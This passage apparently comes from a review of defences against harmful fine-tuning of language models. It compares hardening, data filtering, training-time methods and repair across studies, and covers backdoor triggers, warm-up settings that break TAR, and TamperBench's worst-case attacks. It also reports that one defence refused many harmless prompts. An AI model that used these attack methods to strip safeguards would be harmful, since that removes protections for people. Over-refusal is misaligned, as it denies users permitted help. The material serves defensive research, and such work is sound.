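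Buffer-and-Reinforce was the safest method whenever the upload contained harmful data. Much of its safety comes from the third step, which works as a repair. When Ham and colleagues skipped the harmful module and merged only the safety module after ordinary fine-tuning, the unsafe share fell from 75.2% to 9.6%, but accuracy was only 67.3%. With all three steps, the unsafe share in the same test was 8.4% and accuracy was 77.5%. The harmful module therefore seems to matter mostly for preserving accuracy on the customer's task. It also creates a risk, because the provider has to store a ready-made module for removing the model's refusals and protect it from theft.

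Rankings also changed with the model and the amount of data. LDIFS, which came second on Llama-3 under attack, barely helped Qwen3-4B, where 71.0% of answers were unsafe compared with 72.2% without a defence. Panacea left more unsafe answers than no defence when the upload grew to 1,500 or 2,000 examples. Safe LoRA kept the share of unsafe answers between 22% and 28% as the upload grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, but it cut accuracy on film reviews from 95.8% to 86.8%.

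In the results for hardening, given in the paper's appendix, 57.2% of answers after fine-tuning were unsafe with RepNoise, 58.1% with Booster and 60.9% with Vaccine. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was between 27% and 40%. Ham and colleagues attribute the results to hardening overfitting to the provider's harmful examples, which they say differ from those in the attack. This explanation is consistent with RepNoise's earlier failure against harmful questions from a new source.

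This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Ham and colleagues say they ran these tests on plain Llama-3-8B, but the Buffer-and-Reinforce figures listed beside them, 8.4% and 77.5%, come from the Instruct version. A base model is initially worse at following instructions, which could explain much of the gap in accuracy. The comparison also has no undefended run on the same model and no run with matching harmful data, so it is impossible to tell how much the hardening helped or how much the mismatch hurt the results.

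### Weighting examples instead of removing them

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, propose the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), a training-time defence that resembles a filter. It keeps every uploaded example but learns how much each should count. The model trains on safety examples and on the customer's examples at the same time:

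$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{j}\ell(z^{\text{safe}}_j;\theta)+\sum_{i} s_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta), \qquad s_i=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $w_i$ is a score for the customer's example $z_i$, and $s_i$ is the weight that results from it. The weights always add up to 1, so an example can gain weight only if others lose it. Apart from constant factors and some random noise, each training step changes the scores by

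$$w_i \leftarrow w_i-\eta\, s_i\Big(\ell_i-\sum_k s_k\ell_k\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell_i$ is short for $\ell(z_i;\theta)$. An example with a higher loss than the weighted average loses weight, and one with a lower loss gains it. Harmful examples tend to have high losses because the safety data is teaching the model to refuse such requests, which makes the compliant answers unlikely.

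Suppose a customer uploads four examples with equal weights of 0.25, and their losses are 1, 1, 1 and 5, for an average of 2. The fourth example's score changes by $-0.25\times(5-2)\,\eta=-0.75\eta$, while each of the others rises by $0.25\eta$. Over many steps, the fourth example's weight falls almost to zero. The method is Bayesian because it adds noise to the updates, which makes them sample plausible weights given the customer's data and the safety data.

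A difficult but harmless example can also have a high loss, so BDS could give less weight to the examples the customer most needs the model to learn from. There was no sign of this in the tests. On school mathematics, accuracy was 18.3% with BDS and 15.2% without a defence.

Hu, Shen and colleagues compared BDS with Lisa, hardening methods and, in an appendix, two filters. One filter uses a language model to judge whether each example is harmful to train on. The other, SAFT, uses the model's internal activations to detect harmful examples. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest film reviews.

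| Defence | Kind | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.7% | 93.1% |
| Language model as judge | Filter | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| SAFT | Filter | 27.6% | 91.3% |
| RepNoise | Hardening | 32.1% | 93.0% |
| Vaccine | Hardening | 28.3% | 93.7% |
| Booster | Hardening | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| Lisa | Training-time | 23.7% | 92.3% |
| BDS | Training-time | 1.2% | 93.7% |

This study comes closest of the four to a full comparison, but it includes no repair method. *Jailbreak to Protect* covers hardening, training-time defences and repair, but not filtering.

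The poor results for filtering are weak evidence against it. If a model gives slightly more unsafe answers with a filter than without one, the filter has evidently missed most of the harmful examples, whereas Llama Guard worked well against openly harmful data in the GradShield experiments. The filtering defences also seem to have lacked the 1,000 safety examples that BDS trains on during fine-tuning, which account for much of its benefit. When Hu, Shen and colleagues mixed in these examples without weighting, 11.2% of answers were unsafe at a harmful fraction of 30%, and weighting reduced that to 1.2%. When they kept the weighting but left out the safety examples, about 78% of answers were unsafe. A fairer test would add the same safety examples to the filtered data.

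The comparison with Booster is more informative because it shows when hardening fails. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, Booster's unsafe share was 3.8% with 500 examples, 33.6% with 2,000 and 73.4% with 10,000. With 1,000 examples, it exceeded 68% once 40% of them were harmful. BDS stayed below 2% in all these tests, including one in which every uploaded example was harmful, although Hu, Shen and colleagues gave it five times as many safety examples in that test. It also stayed below 2% when the attacker's examples came from two other collections. Booster relied only on training done before the attack, while BDS was given more refusals to train on at every step.

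Some of BDS's safety may come from refusing harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting false refusals, the BDS model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 2.4%. Hu, Shen and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model's limited language understanding, but they give no figures for an undefended model that would let readers check this explanation.

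### How well did each team tune its rivals?

Researchers who propose a defence usually tune its settings carefully but run competing methods with the settings from earlier papers. Hu, Shen and colleagues say they mostly followed the original configurations. Their figures for the undefended model, Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster exactly match those in the Booster paper, so they probably reused the published numbers. Reusing them is legitimate when the set-up is the same, but it means nobody tuned these methods again for the new comparison.

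Ham and colleagues took more trouble to find good settings for each rival defence. Their results for Lisa on Llama-3 show how much the settings can matter. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the unsafe share was 73.6%, almost as bad as with no defence. It fell to 55.8% with a strength of 1 and 26.8% with a strength of 10. Hossain and colleagues used 1, while Hu, Shen and colleagues used 0.01 after trying values up to 1. The best value may differ between models, but both teams may have made Lisa look worse than it is. Vaccine's settings also varied widely. Hu, Shen and colleagues list a shift length of 5, fifty times the value in SafeTuneBed.

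Lisa is a useful point of comparison because all four studies tested it against harmful fine-tuning. The fourth, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, is a survey that includes its own experiments.

| Study | Model | Harmful fraction | Undefended | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues (Alpaca) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30% | 38.5% | 18.6% |
| Ham and colleagues (mathematics) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10% | 75.2% | 29.9% |
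| Hu, Shen and colleagues (film reviews) | Llama-2-7B | 10% | 33.7% | 23.7% |
| *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* (film reviews) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10% | 89.0% | 78.5% |

The first row counts answers without a refusal phrase, while the other rows give the share of harmful answers. Lisa lowered the figure in every row, by between an eighth and three-fifths. The last row is the least reliable, because accuracy on the film reviews was only 53% without a defence and 55% with Lisa. That is close to chance with two possible labels, so the fine-tuning had taught the model almost nothing.

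Lisa's poor result on clean data in SafeTuneBed may also be due to that set-up. In other experiments on clean data, Lisa lowered the unsafe share from 33.0% to 14.7% (*Jailbreak to Protect*) and from 1.3% to 0.9% (BDS).

Repair methods changed places even more dramatically. Both Wang and colleagues, who proposed Panacea, and Ham and colleagues tested three repairs on Gemma-2-9B-It after fine-tuning it on school mathematics and harmful examples. The undefended results were similar, but the order of the repairs was not. These are the percentages of unsafe answers:

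| Repair | Wang and colleagues | Ham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 56.8 | 7.8 |
| Antidote | 31.0 | 5.3 |
| Panacea | 15.6 | 32.0 |

Panacea went from best to worst. One likely reason is that it needs harmful examples, and Ham and colleagues took the provider's examples from a different collection than the attacker's. Panacea also did much worse in Wang and colleagues' own test with mismatched data. Mismatched data cannot explain the huge improvement in Safe LoRA, which uses no harmful examples. That improvement probably came from Safe LoRA's similarity threshold, which Ham and colleagues set to 0.6 after trying three values.

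In both columns, the authors' own method did best or close to it. The Buffer-and-Reinforce figure for Gemma was 3.0%. A defence's rank in its inventors' paper is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank elsewhere. SafeTuneBed and the lifecycle survey have an advantage because neither was written to promote a defence, though neither team describes tuning each method as thoroughly as Ham and colleagues did.

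### Attacks with a hidden trigger

The attacks described so far make the model answer harmful requests from anyone. An attacker can instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tests such attacks against defences that researchers built for other purposes. One set of tests used five small models that fine-tuning had taught to comply with harmful requests when these came with a long trigger sentence. The survey tested three repairs on these models: Antidote, Safe LoRA and further training on 50 refusals. The table shows how often attacks with the trigger succeeded before and after each repair.

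| Model | Antidote | Safe LoRA | 50 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 84% → 86% |
| Llama-3B | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% | 96% → 100% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% | 82% → 88% |
| Qwen-4B | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% | 64% → 72% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% | 56% → 6% |

Antidote nearly halved attack success on the instruction-tuned Llama-3B but greatly increased it on the base version of the same model. The base model's compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger also rose, from 4% to 88%. The survey attributes this to the base model's lack of solid refusals, which means that deleting weights damages its normal behaviour without removing the backdoor. However, the survey measured attack success by looking for refusal words, so nonsense output would also count as compliance, and some of the rise may reflect a broken model.

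Extra refusal training, which repaired ordinary damage with little effort in other studies, worked on only one of the five models. This makes sense if the 50 training prompts didn't contain the trigger, because the model could then learn to refuse those prompts without changing how it responds to the trigger.

Small differences in this table mean little. Each test used 50 prompts, so one answer changes the result by two percentage points. Attack success before any repair also varies a lot between columns, even for the same model and type of attack. For Qwen-4B-Instruct, it was 4%, 8% and 56%, so a drop of 10 points after Safe LoRA is well within that variation.

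Both weight-editing repairs did worse when the trigger was in the embedding layer, the part of the model that turns each word or word fragment into numbers. This attack made a model mislabel texts instead of answering harmful requests, and it succeeded every time before repair. Safe LoRA cut the success rate to zero in one of six tests but left it at 99.8% or higher in three. Antidote hardly changed the rate in six tests on Llama models but lowered it by 37 and 55 percentage points in two tests on Qwen-4B. In one of those two, accuracy on normal texts fell from 48.0% to 37.5%. Safe LoRA changes only the LoRA matrices and Antidote prunes only linear layers, so neither changes the embedding weights that hold the trigger.

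Safe LoRA also failed against backdoors in LoRA modules that an attacker had prepared for others to download and merge into their models. It lowered attack success by at most about four points, leaving it between 87% and 93%. The backdoor was in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. According to the survey, Safe LoRA's projection could not pick out the harmful part because most of the safety information in the difference between the base and chat weights is in the attention layers.

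The survey also tested hardening against an attacker who plants the trigger by editing weights directly, without fine-tuning. RepNoise lowered attack success on film reviews but not on news classification. Vaccine helped some combinations of model and task and made others more vulnerable. On Llama-3B with news articles, it cut attack success from 40.0% to 9.5%, but accuracy fell from 32.3% to 12.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. This is a harsh test, since both methods aim to resist gradient updates on harmful data and a direct edit involves none. Still, hardening a model may not protect it against every later change to its weights.

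### Who pays, and how often

The shared tests also make it possible to compare how long the defences take. Ham and colleagues timed a job with 1,000 examples on one high-end graphics processor. Ordinary fine-tuning took 3.9 minutes, Lisa 11.4, LDIFS 7.2 and Panacea 18.2. Safe LoRA added 0.9 minutes after training and Antidote 2.1. The slowest was AsFT, a training-time defence that penalises updates outside the direction Safe LoRA treats as safe. It took 203 minutes and needed three times the memory. Lisa's original team found that it added no time, perhaps because the two teams counted the updates on safety data differently.

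The ranking changes when one round of preparation serves many jobs. Buffer-and-Reinforce needs 30 minutes of preparation but then adds only 15 seconds to each job, so its total added time falls below Lisa's at the fifth job. Hu, Shen and colleagues report that a pass through the data takes 2.0 minutes with BDS and 6.4 with Booster. The same reasoning applies here, because Booster's extra work is done only once, while any overhead from BDS recurs with every job. They put that overhead at under 2%, which is surprisingly little for a method that also trains on a batch of safety examples at each step.

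Computing time is a small part of the expense for most of these methods. Collecting good safety examples takes human work, though a provider can reuse them. Customers can also be worse off when a filter discards useful examples or a repair weakens the skill they wanted.

| Stage | Who pays | How often | Data or weights needed | Example of added computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | The developer, plus all users if general ability falls | Once for each model release | Safety examples, and for most methods harmful examples with compliant answers | Booster: 1.3 hours |
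| Data filtering | The provider, plus customers who lose good examples | Every upload | The customer's data, and for some filters the model itself and reference examples | GradShield: about one pass through the data, plus retraining, if the first safety test fails |
| Training-time defence | The provider | Every job | The customer's data, and usually safety examples | Lisa: 7.5 minutes on a 3.9-minute job |
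| Repair | The provider, or whoever downloads the model | Every damaged model | Safe LoRA: a safe and an unsafe version of the model. Antidote: harmful examples. Further safety training: safety examples | Safe LoRA: 0.9 minutes. Antidote: 2.1 minutes |

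## Do the results hold when the training settings change?

Lisa's results in the tests by Ham and colleagues depended heavily on its own settings. The fine-tuning settings matter at least as much, and the customer or attacker may choose them.

Adam, the optimiser behind most fine-tuning, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at most in a single step. After $T$ steps, a weight has moved by no more than about $\eta T$, where

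$$T = \frac{\text{examples}\times\text{passes}}{\text{batch size}}$$

With 1,000 examples, 20 passes and batches of 10, training takes $T = 2{,}000$ steps. A weight can move by up to 0.04 at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, and by up to 0.4 at ten times that rate. The fraction of harmful examples affects how much of this movement comes from them. If it is 10%, each batch contains one harmful example on average.

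Most hardening only delays the damage, so the result can depend on how long the test runs. Suppose one hardened model resists the damage for 200 training steps and another for 1,000. After 100 steps they look equally good, after 500 the second looks far better, and after 2,000 both look useless. Very gentle settings can also make a defence look better than it is, because they barely change the model.

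### Changing one setting at a time

Huang and colleagues tested this sensitivity in their Antidote paper. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B at several learning rates, each time for 20 passes over 5,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were school mathematics. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers, followed by accuracy on the mathematics problems.

| Defence | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
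|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
| RepNoise (hardening) | 70.1 / 12.6 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 75.5 / 24.7 |
| Vaccine (hardening) | 66.0 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 25.8 |
| Lisa (training-time) | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
| LDIFS (training-time) | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |
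| Antidote (repair) | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

At the highest learning rate, the hardening methods and training-time defences all ended within five points of the undefended model. Huang and colleagues conclude that a high learning rate breaks both kinds of defence. This fits Lisa and LDIFS, but Vaccine and RepNoise hardly helped even at $10^{-5}$.

Much of the protection from Lisa and LDIFS came from the model learning less. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Lisa gave 64.4% unsafe answers, 16 points fewer than with no defence, but its accuracy was only 13.6%. Lowering the rate to $10^{-6}$ with no defence gave 14.0% accuracy and 70.3% unsafe answers, so Lisa's advantage at similar accuracy is about six points. LDIFS at the highest rate did worse than training without a defence at a lower learning rate, with 78.5% unsafe answers at about the same accuracy.

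More passes over the training data had a similar effect. After five passes, the model trained with Lisa gave unsafe answers 54.8% of the time but solved only 4.5% of the problems. After ten, it solved 21.7%, and the unsafe share rose to 71.5%. On film reviews, its accuracy stayed below 50%, the level of guessing, until the dataset had 3,000 examples. The unsafe share then rose from 54.0% to 64.3%.

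In Huang and colleagues' results, accuracy without a defence levelled off at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. This only partly supports their argument that customers need high learning rates and many passes over the training data to get good accuracy. A provider could forbid higher rates with little loss of accuracy, but the model would still be unsafe, since 80.1% of its answers were already unsafe at $10^{-5}$.

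The starting model also gave many unsafe answers. Even at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, which barely changes the weights, 52.8% of its answers were unsafe. Every result in these tests falls between roughly 50% and 80%, which makes it hard to tell a good defence from a weak one.

### More steps and more harmful data

Wang and colleagues began with a safer model in their work on Panacea and trained it more gently. They used 1,000 examples, 20 passes, batches of 10 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, which makes 2,000 steps. With 10% harmful data, they tracked Vaccine and RepNoise as training went on. Both models became steadily more harmful, though more slowly than a model with ordinary safety training. The unsafe shares after a full run on school mathematics were as follows:

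| Harmful fraction | Ordinary | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 25.4 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| 15% | 56.2 | 40.3 | 42.9 | 60.7 | 32.7 | 29.1 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 34.8 |

Vaccine clearly helped here, although it had no effect in most of the Antidote tests. The higher learning rate and larger dataset in the Antidote tests probably explain much of the difference, but the models also started from very different levels of safety. Even here, Vaccine's benefit fell from 20 points when 10% of the data was harmful to 12 points when 20% was. Booster, which had done well with film reviews in its own paper, was worse than no defence once 15% of the data was harmful.

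Even the choice of test questions can reverse a result. Wang and colleagues also used AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, after training with 10% harmful data. On this set, 17.7% of the ordinary model's answers were unsafe, compared with 49.6% of Vaccine's. On a third set, Sorry-Bench, Vaccine was again safer, complying with 49.8% of requests compared with the ordinary model's 57.5%.

### Repeating an attack

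Attacks with identical settings can give different results, because chance affects training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the hardened models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, the kind both teams claimed their models could resist.

The original RepNoise code fed the attacker's examples to the model in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The attack became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face.

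For TAR, they repeated three 1,000-step attacks from the original paper, running each five times. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions to about 45%, where guessing gives 25%. In the repeated tests, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score. The best run matters for security because an attacker can keep it and discard the others.

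Qi and colleagues then looked at why some runs failed. On the TAR model, the gradients in the first few steps were extremely large, and the resulting updates seemed to wreck the model before it could relearn anything. An attacker can avoid this with a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from a very low value. The original attacks had used a warm-up of 30 steps or none. With a 100-step warm-up, followed by a gradual decrease in the learning rate, the attack worked consistently. These are routine training settings, so an attacker could find them without knowing anything about TAR.

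The way Tamirisa and colleagues reported their results also hid their defence's weakness to LoRA. The version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and gave an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence but had little effect on the average.

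The study also casts doubt on whether these methods remove harmful knowledge. Training the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model on the data it was meant to preserve its knowledge of, which contained no hazardous biology, largely restored its score on the hazardous questions. Neither dataset could have taught the harmful material, so the models must have retained it.

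The first TAR release's protection failed even without retraining. The model scored at chance on the biology questions in their standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked them in its normal chat format and read the answer from its full reply. A second release fixed this problem but often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.4% before hardening to 4.8%.

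Qi and colleagues tested only two defences, and they accept that both may make attacks harder in some cases. They want developers to make narrower claims, similar to a rating that says a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Searching for the worst settings

TamperBench turns this kind of search into a standard test. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used nine attacks:

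- Training on harmless text from books, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. These two imitate accidental damage.
- Training on harmful requests with compliant answers, again with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.
- Training on a French translation of the harmful data.
- Three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which add a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful examples. One of them, called "competing objectives", presents each request as educational and begins each answer with a warning.
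- An "embedding attack", which leaves the weights alone and searches for artificial input that makes the model comply.

The embedding attack used fixed settings because it was slow. For the others, a search program ran 40 trials on each model, using earlier results to choose what to try next. The learning rate could range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and the limit on steps from 16 to 1,024. The program could also change the prompt format, how the learning rate varied during training and, for LoRA, the rank.

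Hossain and colleagues then picked the most harmful trial that had lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, by no more than 10%. A model that scored 0.45 before the attack had to score at least 0.405 afterwards. Without this cap, the selected model could be one that complies with everything but is too damaged to be much use. For example, Qwen3-8B reached its highest harm score under full fine-tuning when its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. The cap is approximate because they used 560 questions, and chance alone can shift a score by a couple of points.

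The harm score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with an automatic grader. A language model judges whether each answer is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5:

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\times\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and a fully detailed and convincing harmful answer scores 1. After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of requests and its average ratings were 4.82 and 4.75, which gives $0.9\times(3.82+3.75)/8\approx0.85$. This does not mean that 85% of answers were unsafe, because less detailed or convincing answers also lower the score. That is why the smallest models looked somewhat safer than larger ones even though they refused about as rarely.

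All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of them, with an average score of 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful data scored nearly as high, at 0.82, or 0.81 with LoRA. Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after LoRA training on harmful data.

Of the five hardened models, only TAR noticeably lowered the worst case, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. It also refused 38% of requests after the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from answers that left out the required letter, but TAR's score rose only to 0.24 when a language model graded the content instead. The cap is also relative to each model's own starting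 score, so an attacker only had to preserve TAR's reduced ability.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the default settings from the original papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and three other methods changed the average harm score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, the score expected from guessing, and still left an average harm score of at least 0.70.

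### A weaker attack

These attacks are much harsher than the ones some of the defences were designed for. Booster's inventors, for instance, mixed a minority of harmful examples into a customer's data, whereas TamperBench's malicious attacks use only harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a weaker LoRA attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. They searched for the strongest version of this attack on the undefended model, tuned each defence against it, and then searched again for the strongest attacks on the defended model.

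In this test, a tuned Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases, although Booster still lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, however, the harm score was 0.82 or higher for every model and defence, tuned or not.

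Booster can therefore be a good defence or a useless one, depending on who is attacking. Someone with an open-weight model can carry out the strong attack, because they can train on harmful data alone, choose any settings, and run 40 trials in private and keep the most harmful model. A customer of hosted fine-tuning has to upload each dataset to the provider, which can limit the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and reject an upload that is mostly harmful.

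The weak attack is closer to a small hosted job, particularly one where a filter has already removed most of the harmful data. With 16 examples per step, 64 steps cover about 1,000 examples, about 20 of them harmful. This is still a meaningful test, because ten harmful examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But many hosted jobs are longer. If the insurer uploads 10,000 letters and trains for three passes, the job takes 1,875 steps, almost 30 times as many. Hu, Shen and colleagues found that Booster failed on uploads of that size when 10% of the examples were harmful, so its success over 64 steps may not carry over to the insurer's job.

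The Antidote and Panacea tests fall between these extremes. Their mixtures of harmful and ordinary data resemble what a user might upload, but a provider doesn't need to allow a learning rate of $10^{-3}$.

### Claimed and measured resistance

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) puts the limit lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

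Part of this gap may arise because some attacks are measured in training examples and others in steps. With batches of 16, 5,000 examples take only about 310 steps, so a defense could withstand 5,000 examples and still fail against an attack of 1,000 steps. This can't explain TAR's failure, because TAR was claimed to withstand 5,000 steps and failed against attacks of 1,000. The outside assessments are also not fully independent of one another, since Casper helped write TamperBench and an author of the durability study worked on the review of open problems.

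Requiring more fine-tuning steps might not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the need to collect harmful training data would be a bigger obstacle.

### Have filtering and repair faced equally hard tests?

TamperBench covers only hardening, because its attackers have the model's weights, which leaves no provider to filter the data or repair the model. Most of the evidence on how well other defences work under changed settings comes from smaller tests, many run by the defences' own developers.

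Antidote held up better than the other defenses in its own paper. Its unsafe share stayed between 61.8% and 68.8% across learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and fell slightly, from 66.6% to 63.6%, when training went from 10 passes to 40. But after 40 passes the repaired model's accuracy was 13.9%, compared with 24.6% without the repair. Antidote's unsafe share rose only from 61.2% to 64.5% as the harmful fraction went from 5% to 50%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the undefended model's share also rose little, from 76.7% to 80.2%. In the Panacea tests, where the undefended model had much more room to get worse, Antidote's unsafe share rose from 14.0% to 35.3% as the harmful fraction went from 5% to 20%, while Panacea's more than tripled.

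Other experiments contradict the claim that repair doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Lee and colleagues found that the repair method they tested became much less reliable with more passes over the data. In Ham and colleagues' tests, larger uploads made Panacea worse than no defence.

A filter removes the same examples whatever the learning rate, but the training settings determine how damaging the missed examples are. GradShield struggled when 90% of the uploaded examples were harmful, but it also tests the trained model for safety, which can reveal when a high learning rate has made a few missed examples more damaging.

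To match TamperBench, a test of repair would have to search for training settings that preserve the model's accuracy on the customer's task but leave it as harmful as possible after repair. A test of filtering would have to search over both the settings and the data, since an attacker would look for examples that pass the filter and still do damage. Changing one setting at a time, as in the Antidote tests, can miss combinations that are much worse than any single change.

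## Do defences at several stages add up?

A provider can combine defences. For the insurer's job, it could harden the model in advance, filter the letters, mix refusals into the training data and repair the fine-tuned model. Each step takes time or reduces accuracy, so the provider needs to know how much a second defence adds once the first is in place.

### Four ways two defences can combine

Measuring this takes four runs: one with neither defence, one with each defence alone, and one with both. Let $H_0$, $H_A$, $H_B$ and $H_{AB}$ be the percentages of unsafe answers in those runs. There are four main outcomes:

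- *Summing.* The gains add up in percentage points, so $H_{AB} = H_A + H_B - H_0$. This happens if the two defences fix entirely different answers.
- *Independence.* Each defence removes the same share of the harm whether or not the other is present, so $H_{AB} = H_A H_B / H_0$.
- *Overlap.* The pair does better than either defence alone but worse than independence predicts, because both fix some of the same answers.
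- *Interference.* The pair does worse than the better of the two defences alone.

If both defences help, the sum rule predicts a lower unsafe rate than the independence rule, by $(H_0-H_A)(H_0-H_B)/H_0$. Suppose 60% of answers are unsafe with no defence, 30% with A and 20% with B. The independence rule predicts 10%, while the sum rule predicts −10%, which is impossible. The sum rule assumes that the defences fix different answers, but two defences this strong must fix some of the same ones. The actual rate can be lower than the sum rule predicts if the pair fixes answers that neither defence fixes alone.

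### Safety training with a training-time defence

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, did all four runs for ordinary safety training combined with each of two training-time defences. They did not test hardening or filtering. They taught the base version of Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, and gave some copies safety training on up to 7,774 harmful prompts paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers.

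SafeInstr, the simpler of the two defences, mixes safety examples into the customer's data. Backdoor-enhanced alignment (BEA) uses a backdoor, normally an attacker's technique, as a defence. The provider puts a secret string in front of a few harmful requests, pairs them with refusals and adds them to the customer's data, so the model learns to associate the string with refusing harmful requests. Once the model is in use, the provider silently adds the string to every prompt.

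The customer's data was Alpaca, SAMSum (chat dialogues with summaries), 100 list-style questions from Alpaca ("List"), or 100 of the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023 ("Pure Bad"). The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning and the two rules' predictions, calculated from the first three columns of results.

| Data and defence | Neither | Safety training only | Defence only | Both | Sum rule | Independence rule |
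|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, SafeInstr | 55.3 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 18.5 |
| Alpaca, BEA | 55.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| SAMSum, SafeInstr | 55.7 | 29.7 | 17.7 | 2.7 | below 0 | 9.4 |
| SAMSum, BEA | 55.7 | 29.7 | 26.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| List, SafeInstr | 79.0 | 69.7 | 54.7 | 60.7 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| List, BEA | 79.0 | 69.7 | 14.0 | 53.7 | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| Pure Bad, SafeInstr | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
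| Pure Bad, BEA | 75.3 | 64.0 | 24.7 | 27.3 | 13.3 | 21.0 |

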